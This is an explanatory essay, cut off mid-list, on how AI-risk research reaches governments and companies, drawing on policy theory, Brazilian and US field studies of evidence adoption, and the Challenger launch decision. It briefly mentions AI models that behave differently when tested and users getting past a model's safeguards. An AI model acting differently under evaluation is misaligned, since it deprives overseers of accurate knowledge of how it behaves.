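# How knowledge of AI risk moves between researchers, governments and companies

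## What knowledge translation is and who takes part in it

Knowledge translation means getting research findings to people who can act on them, in a form they can use, and bringing those people's questions back to researchers. The term comes from health research, where the people who act are doctors, nurses, hospital managers and health ministries. In the study of AI risk, the harm that artificial intelligence systems may do through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, they are mostly legislators, regulators, officials and company executives. If a team finds that a model helps untrained people carry out dangerous laboratory work, the finding can help protect people only after someone with authority over the model, or over the law that governs it, learns of it, understands it and acts on it.

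People practised knowledge translation before it had that name. In the United States, the Smith-Lever Act of 1914 formalised agricultural extension, in which agents at the land-grant universities took research on seed, land management and livestock to farmers and ranchers. The modern vocabulary comes from health research. In 2000 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the federal body that funds health research in Canada, defined knowledge translation as a changing, repeating process that includes synthesis, dissemination, exchange and the "ethically-sound" application of knowledge. Its purpose was to improve Canadians' health, provide better health services and products, and strengthen the health care system. Most people in the field still start from that wording, though many prefer another name for the process. In 2006, Graham and colleagues found 29 different terms for it, including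 knowledge transfer and knowledge mobilisation, in the publications of 33 health research funders.

The Canadian definition lists four separate activities. Synthesis means combining the studies on a question before anyone acts on a single one. Dissemination means getting the result to an audience that can read it. Exchange means that researchers and the people who will use the research communicate in both directions, so that the users have a say in what researchers study. Application means putting the knowledge to use, and the definition covers only application that is "ethically-sound".

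All four carry over to AI risk, though the conditions are harder. A doctor can apply a trial result to the next patient without parliament's approval, and medicine has many finished trials to draw on. A finding about an AI model may be out of date when the next model appears, and acting on it often depends on a single decision by a board or a legislature. AI companies also hold much of the evidence about their own products. Drug makers do too, but a regulator examines their trials before a drug can be sold, and most countries have no comparable licence for general-purpose AI models.

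Rewording a result is a small part of knowledge translation. In a paper that the US National Academies commissioned, Linos treats the movement of evidence into policy as a behavioural problem with three barriers. Officials must know and value the evidence, carry the right lesson into a new setting, and then act on it at scale. Only the second resembles translation in the everyday sense. Existing procedures affect the third, and field experiments in American city governments have found that they strongly influence what gets adopted. Even after adoption, results can weaken. Linos cites estimates that between 50 and 90 percent of evidence-based programmes have smaller effects once governments expand them.

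### The parties

Seven groups produce, pass on and use most of the knowledge about AI risk. One is independent evaluators, outside organisations such as the American non-profit METR that run evaluations (structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do). Another is government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which run similar tests for the state but generally cannot forbid a model's release.

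| Party | What it knows | What it decides | Time scale | What brings reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | Methods, mechanisms, comparisons over time; seldom a company's unreleased models | What to study and publish | Months to years | Publications, citations, grants |
| Company safety teams | Tests of unreleased models, incidents, details of training | Which tests to run, what to recommend to management | Weeks, following the release schedule | Work that colleagues can use before launch; standing among researchers |
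| Independent evaluators | Results on several companies' models, as far as the companies give access | What to test and, within access agreements, what to publish | Weeks before a release, months for their own studies | A name for accuracy, funding, further access |
| Government institutes | Test results and, in some cases, intelligence about threats | What to test and what to tell ministers | Weeks for a test, years for a budget | Usefulness to ministers, technical reputation |
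| Regulators | The law, complaints, company filings | Guidance, investigations, penalties | Months to years | Decisions that hold up in court |
| Legislators and their staff | Voters, interest groups, what can pass | Laws, budgets, hearings | Days for a staff request, a session for a bill | Re-election and credit; for staff, being of use to the member |
| Executives and boards | Finances, competitors, product plans | Release, delay, spending on safety | Days to a financial quarter | Revenue, market position, no scandal or lawsuit |

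The rows are generalisations, but the last column explains much of what goes wrong. Journals favour new findings, while many policy questions concern ordinary things that researchers have already studied and now need only summarise. An interviewee in Policy Unstuck, a newsletter about influencing policy, therefore describes an inverse relationship between what is interesting enough to publish and what matters for policy. Jed Kolko, an economist who spent two years as Under Secretary for Economic Affairs in the US Commerce Department, wrote about the same problem from a policymaker's perspective in *The economic research policymakers actually need*. A forum post, *On what research policymakers actually need*, lists what he found helpful: new data and measures, analysis that quantifies or simulates a policy decision, and broad overviews of a literature, which are unlikely to get anyone promoted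 in a university department.

At the workshop behind *The Future of Research on Social Technologies* (2024), many academics wanted their work to influence policy, but some were unsure how, or how much, to engage with it. Participants from the policy world advised them to focus on clear messages and leave out the fine detail. This advice is sensible, but critics of translation point out that it has a drawback.

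Researchers who work for the state do not necessarily see officials as their main audience. MITRE (2022), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, cited a 2021 review of one division of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal laboratory for measurement and standards. The reviewers found that the division regarded researchers who develop technology as its primary audience, and Congress and policymakers as its secondary one. Its papers, data sets, tools and guidelines followed from that choice.

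Legislators tend to ask a different question from the one researchers have answered. *How to Translate Research Findings into Policy*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, began as advice to a meeting of economists. It observes that most policymakers care a great deal about who wins and who loses from a change and much less about efficiency in the abstract. The same mismatch occurs in AI when a researcher reports an average failure rate and a legislator wants to know which constituents bear the failures.

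Knowledge of a model and authority over it also belong to different people. A company's safety team may be the first to know that a model is dangerous, but its executives decide whether to release it. Legislators make the most binding decisions and usually know the least about the model. A company can also train and release a new model while a bill is still in committee. This worsens what writers on the subject call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early on weak evidence and too late on good evidence.

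### Knowledge brokers

Knowledge brokers are people and organisations that link those who produce research with those who use it. Their work is mostly social. They find out what an official needs to know and by when, work out which researcher can answer, and put the two in touch before the decision. In Penn State's podcast episode *The Knowledge Mobilization Problem* (2023), staff of a university programme that does this for American lawmakers explain that writing papers is necessary, but that someone must also connect researchers and lawmakers "in a timely and relevant manner". The university's *Research Translation Platform* likewise pairs researchers with legislative officials and commits itself to non-partisan use of evidence.

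AI companies hire their own brokers under other titles. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022), a study of job postings and interviews, found that the second most common category of posting was for researchers in law, philosophy and the social sciences. Employers wanted them to act as "a liaison and translator between research, product, policy, and legal teams" and to test AI systems, so the same person might produce a finding and carry it to those who decide. This saves a step, but it leaves no one in between who could question whether the finding is sound.

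*The Policy Deficit in AI x Social-Emotional Learning Research* (2026), a study of research on AI in education, treats the policy passages in academic papers as potential knowledge brokers, and explicit recommendations as links in the chain from evidence to decision. Such passages help readers who have already found the paper. But readers cannot ask a passage follow-up questions or use it to send information back to the researcher, so the term "knowledge broker" is better kept for people and organisations.

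The transfer of knowledge that is most often missing is from researchers to governments. The Global Center on AI Governance's *How do we foster inclusive and collaborative AI policy research* recommends a shared repository where policymakers can find AI research and AI researchers can find policy, on the grounds that research communities often keep good track of policy, while governments do not adequately synthesise academic research for their own use.

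### What officials do with research, and what experts do for officials

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, spent much of the 1970s studying what happened to the social research that governments paid for. She found few cases in which a study had led directly to a decision. In a 1979 essay she distinguished seven meanings of "using" research, and later writers have mostly worked with three. Instrumental use is direct, as when an AI company delays a release because an evaluation has shown that users can get around the model's safeguards. Conceptual use changes how people understand a problem, as when legislators read that some models behave differently when tested and begin to ask every company how it tests, without planning a bill. Symbolic use justifies a decision already made. For example, a minister who has settled on light regulation might announce it in a speech that cites a study finding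 little risk.

Outsiders often cannot tell these kinds of use apart. The Knight Foundation's *Bridging the Divide* describes what happened after researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory helped a newspaper reporter investigate Meta. Meta said it was setting up an internal task force to address the findings, leaders in Congress announced inquiries, and New Mexico's attorney general used the story to support a lawsuit that accused Meta of enabling child sexual exploitation. The task force looks like instrumental use, but that depends on what it went on to change, and organizations are also known to announce task forces instead of making changes.

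In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles for experts. A pure scientist publishes and leaves the consequences to others, like a university group that releases a method for inspecting the inside of a neural network. A science arbiter only answers a decision-maker's factual questions, like an evaluator who tells a regulator whether a model can find unknown flaws in software. An issue advocate argues for one policy, as Brian Chen and Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research institute in New York, did in a 2025 brief on why banning state AI regulation is a bad idea (Data & Society, *Our Year in Review*, 2025). An honest broker sets out the range of options, so a minister worried about models that anyone can download would hear the cases for licensing, staged release, liability and leaving things alone.

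Pielke argued that the right role depends on whether people agree about the goal and whether the science is reasonably certain. When both conditions hold, facts can settle the matter and an arbiter is enough. In AI risk, often neither holds, because people disagree about how large the danger is and how much of it is worth accepting for a given benefit. That leaves advocacy and honest brokering. Pielke was most critical of stealth advocates, who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

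But experts do not always get to choose their role. *AI policymaking as drama* (Powell and McKelvey, 2024), written from the perspective of two researchers facing yet another round of AI consultations in Britain and Canada, describes the role of the "expert" there as often ambivalent. An academic who submits evidence may believe she is widening the ministry's options, while the ministry needs her name on its list of people consulted. She then acts as an honest broker, but the ministry makes what Weiss calls symbolic use of her evidence.

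### The objection that relationships matter more

The main objection to the idea of translation comes from Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025). In *Troubling translation*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, they argue that the common call for researchers simply to "translate" their insights into policy overlooks how complex policymaking is. From two case studies, they conclude that meaningful relationships are key to embedding sociotechnical research in AI governance, as well as translation.

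Sociotechnical research studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) explains a system's success or failure by what happens "in the middle", between the social and the technical. For example, software might rank job applicants evenly in a laboratory test but lead to unfair hiring because managers overrule it for some candidates and not for others. Reducing that finding to one clear message produces either "the software is fair" or "the software is biased", and both are wrong. The advice to leave out the details therefore does more damage to findings of this sort than to a simple measurement, such as how often a model completes a given cyberattack.

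Charley Johnson, who co-wrote the article, used to lead the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, according to Internet Policy Review's note on him. This Data & Society network has more than 500 scholars, practitioners and government leaders. His work there, like the article's two cases, gives some idea of the relationships he values. The network holds private events because officials who must represent their institution speak from talking points and share less. In private, they can say what puzzles or constrains them, and a researcher can learn the real question while there is still time to work on it.

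The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, went further than meeting with experts and hired them. Erie Meyer was its chief technologist, according to Georgetown Law's page about her. The CFPB's *Hiring technologists to protect consumers* describes a structure in which the chief technologist advised the director, senior technologists reported to the heads of enforcement and supervision, and the rest worked in project teams, so officials could ask a colleague how a product worked.

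Research ICT Africa's *Learning from the Just AI Conference* (2026) credits a framework for AI governance to sustained engagement among researchers, policymakers, civil society and technical experts, and holds that such dialogue is most valuable when it goes beyond consultation. A person quoted in the Hewlett Foundation's *Why the U.S. needs more cyber translators* calls relationships the real currency of politics, and adds that the person who matters on an issue may be a mid-level bureaucrat or a first-term representative. An outsider will not learn who that person is by sending the minister a well-written brief.

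The evidence that relationships matter is weaker than the agreement about it suggests. Two case studies can show how research reached a policy and what part relationships played, but not how often relationships fail to influence policy or whether a good brief from a stranger would have worked as well. Several of the supporting accounts come from organisations that run networks or convene people, which are likely to notice the occasions when relationships helped. *Improving the Influence of Evidence in Policy Creation*, Guillot-Wright and Oliver's ethnographic study of a programme that connects researchers with policymakers, also gives relationship-building a prominent place, but does so in setting out the problem, before reporting any results.

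If contact with officials has to exist before the finding does, a research group ought to start building it when the project begins and budget for it separately. These relationships are also fragile, because they can end when someone leaves their job. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, who left the US administration in 2023, told Federal News Network (2025) that tens of thousands of federal workers had since left through dismissal, pressure or retirement, and called it a loss of real capacity. A research group that knew several officials well may have lost all of those contacts. Agreements between institutions last better. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Partnerships Between Researchers and Policymakers Help Ensure That Evidence Is Relevant* (2021) reports that formal collaborations have helped American states continue evidence projects through changes of leadership and staff, and cites New York's consortium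 of criminal justice scholars as an example.

The objection applies mainly to the narrow meaning of translation, in which a researcher finishes a study and then rewords it for officials. The Canadian definition already included exchange, and Oduro and colleagues say "not just translation", so they don't reject translation altogether. Their institute, Data & Society, still does a good deal of translation. It reports that in 2025 it issued a series of policy briefs, commented to the Food and Drug Administration on chatbots and mental health, and submitted a statement for the record to a House committee.

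An official who trusts a researcher will accept that researcher's mistakes as readily as their good results. Companies also build relationships with officials, and can afford more staff for this than universities can. When a finding is written down with its methods, people outside the relationship can check it, including rival researchers and a judge reviewing the regulator's decision.

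## Finding out how a decision will be made

Correct, clear and relevant research won't affect a decision if it reaches the wrong person or arrives after the decision is made. An official may also agree with the research but have no form, budget line or meeting through which to act on it. Researchers can avoid some of these failures by learning how an organisation makes decisions before working out what to tell it.

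Suppose a researcher has found that a popular chatbot's safeguards against dangerous medical advice fail far more often in Portuguese than in English, and she wants a health regulator to act. She needs to know who decides, since the head of the agency may sign the guidance while a unit chief two levels down decides whether the issue gets that far. She also needs to know who advises, usually the staff member who drafts the options paper and the people that staff member consults. She needs to know the schedule, because if the agency revises its guidance once a year and freezes the draft in September, a report that arrives in October waits eleven months. The procedure may also restrict what counts, for instance to evidence filed in a public consultation.

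Researchers more easily forget to ask what happens if nobody acts. The chatbot is already on the market, so it stays there unless the regulator moves. If chatbots needed a licence, as drugs do, it would stay off the market until the regulator approved it, and the same evidence would count for much more. The researcher should also ask who would lose from acting and who loses from waiting. The company would pay for retesting, the agency's staff would lose time they had promised to other work, and Portuguese speakers are harmed by delay. People who would lose from action tend to have a representative in the discussion, while those harmed by inaction often do not.

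### Four accounts of how organisations choose

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and in papers of the 1950s that nobody has the time, information or mental capacity to compare all the options and pick the best, as the textbook decision-maker does. He called what people do instead "satisficing". They look at options one at a time, in the order they turn up, and take the first that is good enough. If a long search produces nothing, they lower the standard.

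An optimiser picks the option x with the highest value u(x), while a satisficer with an acceptable level a picks the first x it considers for which u(x) ≥ a. Suppose a ministry wants a rule on testing chatbots and would accept anything its officials rate 6 or better. If three proposals arrive that they would rate 4, 7 and 9, in that order, they adopt the second and never study the third. Simon's account therefore implies that a researcher should bring a workable proposal early and find out what the organisation regards as good enough. If officials believe the present rules are already good enough, they will not be interested in a better alternative until someone shows that those rules fall short.

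Satisficing describes how one person searches for an option. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, asked how a government of many people chooses. His *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways. In the rational-actor version, the United States weighs its options like a single person and chooses a naval blockade because it shows resolve without starting a war. In the organisational version, governments are collections of agencies that follow their own procedures. This explains why Soviet crews built missile sites in Cuba much as they did at home, without camouflage, which allowed American analysts to recognise them. In the political version, the blockade resulted from days of bargaining among advisers with different jobs and interests, some of whom wanted an air strike.

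Allison's three models suggest different work for a researcher. If she thinks the organisation is a rational actor, she shows how her finding bears on its stated goals. If procedures drive the outcome, she reads the manuals and looks for the step where her finding could be considered. If bargaining drives it, she lists the people involved and looks for one who would gain from raising the finding. Allison argued that all three models can be true of one decision, and that an outsider who thinks only about goals will miss most of what happens.

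Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen moved further from the textbook account of decision-making in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972). They had in mind organisations such as universities, where goals are vague, nobody quite knows which methods work, and people drift in and out of meetings. There, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for deciding arrive more or less independently. A meeting is like a bin into which people throw whatever they have with them, and timing largely determines which solution is matched to which problem. In their computer simulation, decisions usually solved no problem, because participants made them either before any problem had become attached or after the problems had moved on to another meeting. The lesson for a researcher is to keep turning up with the finding ready. Cohen and March later gave university leaders similar advice,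 to spend time and persist, because most people in a loosely run organisation do neither.

John Kingdon adapted this model to the American federal government. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he interviewed people in and around Washington over several years about health and transport. He described three streams: the problems that officials are paying attention to, the proposals that specialists are discussing, and the political mood. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the three. Some windows open on schedule, as when a law comes up for renewal, and others open after an accident or an election. They close too quickly for anyone to design a good proposal after they open, so the researcher drafts the measure, estimates its cost and has specialists criticize it beforehand. If an AI system then causes a public accident, she can offer an incident-reporting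 scheme that week.

These accounts rest on reasoning, case histories, interviews and simulation, and they are better for explaining past decisions than for predicting future ones. It is hard to think of a law that would not fit Kingdon's streams. Allison's claim about procedures is easier to check, because one can count how often organisations adopt options that fit their procedures and how often they adopt options that do not.

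### What Brazilian mayors did with research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) is the more encouraging of two large field studies. The researchers worked in Brazil with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan body that trains and represents local governments. Brazilian mayors suit such a study because they are directly elected and have considerable power over local policy.

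In a first experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They also had tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn the result of a real trial. On average they gave up tickets worth about 36 dollars by the researchers' conversion. Officials who saw a result tended to move their estimates towards it, though about a quarter did not change theirs. On average they showed no tendency to accept only results that confirmed what they already thought.

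Officials also gave larger trials more weight, but the difference was smaller than the sample sizes justified. Under standard assumptions, the weight a person puts on a new study, relative to the weight on their earlier belief, should grow in proportion to the study's sample size. The Colombian trial had 10.9 times as many participants as the Jamaican one, but officials gave it only 1.8 times the relative weight. It is not clear whether they trusted the larger trial too little or the smaller one too much.

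The second experiment measured a policy outcome, whether towns sent letters reminding people to pay their taxes. In late 2016, 1,818 incoming mayors of towns with 5,000 to 100,000 people attended a convention. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on the letters, and 37.9 percent of those invited came. A local presenter explained what the letters contain, gave the results of several randomised trials and handed out a short brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which towns had been invited telephoned mayors and tax officials to ask whether the town sent reminders. They reached someone in 81 percent of the towns.

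Mayors who attend a session on taxes may differ from those who stay away, so Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they had invited with those they had not, then divided the difference by the share of invited mayors who came. Attending raised the chance that a town used reminder letters by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of about 32 percent. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the plausible range runs from roughly zero to 21. Tax officials reported about the same effect as mayors did, which makes it less likely that the mayors were just being polite. The officials' beliefs about the letters had also become more accurate, so the information had apparently passed from the mayor to the tax office.

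The researchers acknowledge that the conditions were favourable. Reminder letters are cheap, easy and not obviously controversial. A trusted organisation hosted the session, and well-known universities backed it. The researchers also could not rule out that a recommendation without any evidence would have worked as well.

### What American cities did with their own trials

The second study looked at what happened after trials ended, which most evaluations do not do. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public services, opened a North American office in 2015 and helped cities test small changes to letters, postcards and emails that asked residents, for example, to pay a fine, register a business or turn up for a police recruitment test. On average the better wording raised the response by 1.9 percentage points from a base of 15 percent. For *Bottlenecks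 for Evidence Adoption* (2023), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos took 73 of these randomised trials, run with 67 departments in 30 cities, and spent a year from March 2021 asking each department what it now sent out. They counted a trial as adopted if the department had used a tested version at any time since the trial.

Departments had adopted 20 of the 73, or 27 percent, which was low for such easy cases. City staff had helped design the messages, lawyers and communications teams had cleared them, and the evidence came from the city's own residents. Fifteen staff contacts mentioned the results years later, and 14 remembered them correctly.

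The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption. Cities adopted 25 percent of the messages that had done no better than the old practice, 25 percent of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30 percent of those with a significant positive effect. Adoption rose more steeply with the size of the effect, from 17 percent in the bottom third of trials to 38 percent in the top third, but with 73 trials that could be chance. Larger cities adopted slightly more. Adoption was 33 percent where a staff member who had worked on the trial was still in the department and 19 percent where everyone had left, but this difference was also not statistically significant.

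Whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial mattered far more than the other features. The city adopted the change in 14 of the 21 trials that only reworded an existing letter or email (67 percent), and in 6 of the 52 trials where it had sent nothing of the kind before (12 percent).

Before publication, DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, mostly researchers and staff of similar units, to forecast the results. A brief with the same title, by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024), gives the forecasts for existing and new messages.

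| Trials | Adoption experts predicted | Adoption observed |
|---|---|---|
| All 73 | 32% | 27% |
| Smallest third of effects | 13% | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 49% | 38% |
| Changed an existing message | 41% | 67% |
| Introduced a new message | 30% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the average was close, but they badly underestimated the gap between existing and new messages, expecting 11 points when it was 55. Government employees in the sample did better, expecting 22 points, which is still less than half the actual gap.

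Cities weren't randomly assigned to have an existing letter, so something else could explain the gap. The cost of printing a new letter is unlikely to be the reason, because the gap was nearly identical for emails and other online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. The gap also persisted between trials within the same city, which suggests it isn't just that better-run cities both send more letters and adopt more findings. With every available control added, the gap was 60 points. Unmeasured differences between departments could still explain it, and 21 trials is a small group.

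DellaVigna and colleagues favour organisational inertia as the explanation, meaning that organisations tend to keep their existing procedures and adopt only what fits them. They separate the effort of sending anything at all from the effort of choosing the words. Where a letter already goes out every year, someone has the job of sending it, so sending it takes almost no extra effort. After a trial of a new letter, nobody has that job, and the city goes back to sending nothing. This fits the data, in which every city that failed to adopt a new message sent nothing afterwards, rather than a worse version. Cities dropped even two new messages that had raised the response by more than 20 points.

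Evidence did seem to matter once the routine was in place. Among the existing messages, cities adopted 9 of the 10 that had a significant effect and 5 of the 11 that did not, but with so few trials this is suggestive at best. City officials who had let a successful message lapse, and others outside the trials, also rated what would help them adopt such messages. They ranked priority from senior decision-makers first, and stronger evidence and reminders last.

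The trials would have improved the targeted outcomes by an average of 2.7 points if the cities had kept every message with a positive effect, but what they adopted yields only 0.89 points.

### Why the two results are compatible, and what carries over to AI

Evidence changed policy in Brazil and hardly mattered in the United States, but the studies made different comparisons. Hjort and colleagues compared leaders who had heard the research with leaders who had not. The American departments all had their results already, and the study there compared strong evidence with weak evidence, and messages that fitted an existing mailing with messages that did not. Telling a leader about a policy for the first time can matter a good deal even if a larger effect size would have added little.

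The Brazilian and American results are also closer than they look. About 68 percent of Brazilian towns in the comparison group sent no reminders. If the mayors who attended were otherwise like that group, a rise of 10 points means that about 15 percent of their towns that would have sent no reminders started sending them. That is close to the 12 percent of new messages that American cities kept. In both countries, most governments that learned of a cheap, tested and unfamiliar measure did not adopt it.

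DellaVigna and colleagues also re-analysed the Brazilian data, looking for letters that contained all the recommended wording. They estimated that the session moved 3.5 percent of attending mayors' towns a step towards such letters. When they allowed the rate to differ for towns already sending a letter, the estimate for those towns was 42 percent, with a standard error of 21 percentage points. A different model fits the data about as well, so they call this reading reasonable but not proven. The choice of audience probably helped in Brazil too, because the researchers spoke to mayors, who had the authority to set priorities. The American officials said they lacked that authority.

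Neither study concerned AI, and both dealt with measures that almost nobody opposes. A rule that makes a company delay a model has opponents who can hire lawyers to fight it. Its benefits are hard to count because they are accidents that do not happen, and no city department can run a trial of it in three months. A single information session would probably influence a minister less on such a rule than it influenced mayors on tax letters. A field experiment on American state legislators has tested what draws their attention, but getting attention is only an early step toward adoption.

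Inertia probably carries over better, since it depends on ordinary features of organisations such as job descriptions and annual calendars. A finding about failures in Portuguese is more likely to be used if it adds a test to a list that a company already runs, or a question to a form that a regulator already collects, than if it is presented as the case for a new programme. AI companies have their own release procedures, and a result may or may not fit into them. DellaVigna and colleagues conjecture that inertia affects firms too, except where software adopts the winning version automatically.

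Researchers who follow this advice too closely, and only propose amendments to existing forms, will leave the largest gaps alone. The forms were written for older products and may have no line for a risk such as loss of human control over a system. For those gaps, the American results suggest planning the routine together with the measure. Before the pilot ends, the work has to be in someone's job description, with money for the second year. Many AI offices are also young, and their procedures are still open to change. Whoever helps to write the first version of a reporting form may have more influence than anyone who later tries to amend it, though neither study tested that.

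### The Challenger launch decision

Inertia explains why officials drop a good idea, but not how an organisation proceeds with something that its own specialists have just called dangerous. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals let hot gas through. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against the launch the evening before, but the senior officials who approved it never heard their objection.

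NASA reviewed every launch at four levels. Contractors such as Thiokol certified their own parts at Level IV. Project managers at NASA's centres were Level III, including Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at the Marshall Space Flight Center. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, was Level II, and the associate administrator for space flight was Level I. Since December 1982 NASA had classed the booster seals as a part that had no back-up and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after damage on an earlier flight, the booster project placed a formal constraint on further launches, which Mulloy then waived for six flights in a row. According to the commission, officials at Levels I and II did not know that the constraint existed. The review papers for Challenger did not mention the seals.

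The engineers knew a good deal, though less than people often assume. Each joint had two rubber-like O-rings, one behind the other. After a January 1985 launch with the rings at a calculated 53°F (12°C), they found that hot gas had passed the first ring and blackened the grease in front of the second. An October launch at 75°F left a smaller, greyer trace. In a bench test, Arnold Thompson had squeezed a ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the ring kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it lost contact for more than ten minutes. But test firings on the ground with rings at 47 to 50°F went well. Thompson's colleague Roger Boisjoly had warned Thiokol's vice-president for engineering in July 1985 that a failure could kill people. In August the company briefed NASA headquarters, which chose to keep flying while the joint was redesigned.

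Forecasters expected temperatures of 26 to 29°F on the morning of 28 January. Thiokol's engineers met the afternoon before, and at 5.45 p.m. they told Marshall managers by telephone that they were worried. One Marshall manager, Judson Lovingood, understood this as a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, thought the engineers had only raised questions that needed looking into. He later told the commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

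The main teleconference started at about 8.45 p.m. and linked Thiokol's plant in Utah, Marshall, and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Thiokol's engineers presented faxed charts, some of them handwritten. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he could not, except that the cold was "away from goodness" in their data. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, then recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on record. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had flown 24 times without any temperature rule for the joint, that gas had also passed a ring on a warm day, and that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch. He later conceded that he had said something about not being able to launch until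 April.

Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call and took about thirty minutes. Thompson drew the joint on a pad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Each stopped when he felt nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favor of launching. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to "take off his engineering hat". Four managers then reversed the recommendation. Thiokol rejoined the call at about 11 p.m. and read out its new position. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

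Shortly afterwards Mulloy called Aldrich about rough seas that would delay the ships collecting the spent boosters. He did not mention the seals, because he thought Level III had settled that issue. At 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told the director of the Marshall center only that Thiokol had raised a concern and that they had resolved it. The director testified that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch.

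Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had been reversed. In every earlier review, Thiokol had needed to show that the boosters were ready. That night, he said, the company was trying to prove that they would fail, and it could not. He noticed the reversal only days later. Under the usual burden of proof, Thiokol's inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait.

The commission that investigated the Challenger accident blamed poor communication and a management structure that let safety problems bypass senior officials. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission judged that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, spent years studying the records and reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that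 managers had followed the rules, rather than knowingly breaking them to keep to a schedule, and that over several years the participants had come to regard damage to the seals as normal. When erosion first appeared, they investigated, explained it and accepted it, so the next case fell within what they had already accepted. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Pressure to keep flying made each acceptance easier, and the division of work kept most people from seeing the whole pattern.

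Vaughan also explains why the engineers lost the argument. In NASA's technical culture, people were expected to support their arguments with numbers, and that night the engineers had only evidence from two flights and their own judgement. They shared that culture, which may be why nobody spoke when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. Boisjoly told the commission that he had had his say and that management was entitled to decide. If Vaughan is right, honest managers and brave engineers would not have been enough to stop the launch. An outsider who brings a warning to such an organisation has to find out which similar warnings its members have already explained away.

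*Tufte and the charts.* Edward Tufte, an American statistician who writes on the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had the right theory but hid it in bad charts. None of the 13 charts plotted damage against temperature for all the flights, and they left out 92 percent of the temperature data, including the data for every flight without damage. According to Vice's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger*, he also criticised the charts for ordering the flights by launch date. Tufte drew the graph he thought the engineers should have shown, with damage rising as temperature falls and the forecast temperature for Challenger's launch far to the left. He wrote that nobody would have dared to launch with that graph in front of them.

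Boisjoly answered Tufte in an article with Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002). They wrote that the engineers knew the ring temperature for only two of the damaged flights and so could not have drawn the graph. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures, among other things, in September 1985 and received nothing. They also argued that Tufte had plotted the wrong things. His damage scale mixed erosion of the rings with the real danger, which was that a cold ring would not seal at all. His temperatures mixed air with rings, though on the January 1985 flight the air was at 64°F and the rings at 53°F. They added that NASA had known about the problem with the joint since August 1985, so the charts contained nothing new.

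Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but his evidence about what information the engineers had that evening is better than Tufte's. Robison and colleagues grant that the presentation could have been better. Tufte's general point also holds, because judging whether cold matters requires the temperatures for flights without damage. But the time to get those temperatures was the autumn, from whoever at NASA held the weather records.

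A better chart would probably not have reached the people who could stop the launch either, since Aldrich and his superior saw no charts. But a chart that kept Lund and Mason firm would have been enough, because Hardy had said that he would not overrule the contractor. The engineers spent the evening trying to persuade NASA, when they needed to keep their own company from reversing its refusal.

### Questions to answer before approaching an organisation

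- Who has the authority to decide, and who can settle the matter before it reaches that person?
- Who writes the paper that the decision-maker will read, and whose advice does that writer trust?
- On what date do the options close, as opposed to the date of the announcement?
- What kind of evidence does the procedure accept, and does any of it have to come from the organisation itself? If so, has anyone asked for it yet?
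- What happens if nobody acts, and who has to prove what to change that?
- Which existing form, test, letter or meeting could carry the change, and whose job is it to run it next year?
- Who pays if the organisation acts, and who pays if it does not?
- Has the organisation seen a warning like this before, and how did its staff explain it?
- If the first person to hear the finding decides that it is resolved, who else is entitled to hear it, and by what route?

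## Wording a technical result for someone who must decide

A researcher who knows who will make a decision, and by when, still has to word her finding so that this person can use it. Scientists usually report only the measurement and a few remarks on its limits. The decision-maker then has to make a choice, and if the researcher hasn't explained what the finding means for that choice, an assistant or a journalist will guess.

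Suppose the researcher who found that a chatbot's safeguards fail more often in Portuguese is now writing to the health regulator. She needs to include six things.

1. What she measured. She put the same 400 dangerous medical questions to the chatbot in both languages. It gave harmful advice 12 times in English and 60 times in Portuguese.
2. What this implies outside the test. She wrote the questions to provoke failures, so ordinary patients probably get harmful advice less than 15 percent of the time. She expects the gap between the languages to persist with ordinary questions but has not checked.
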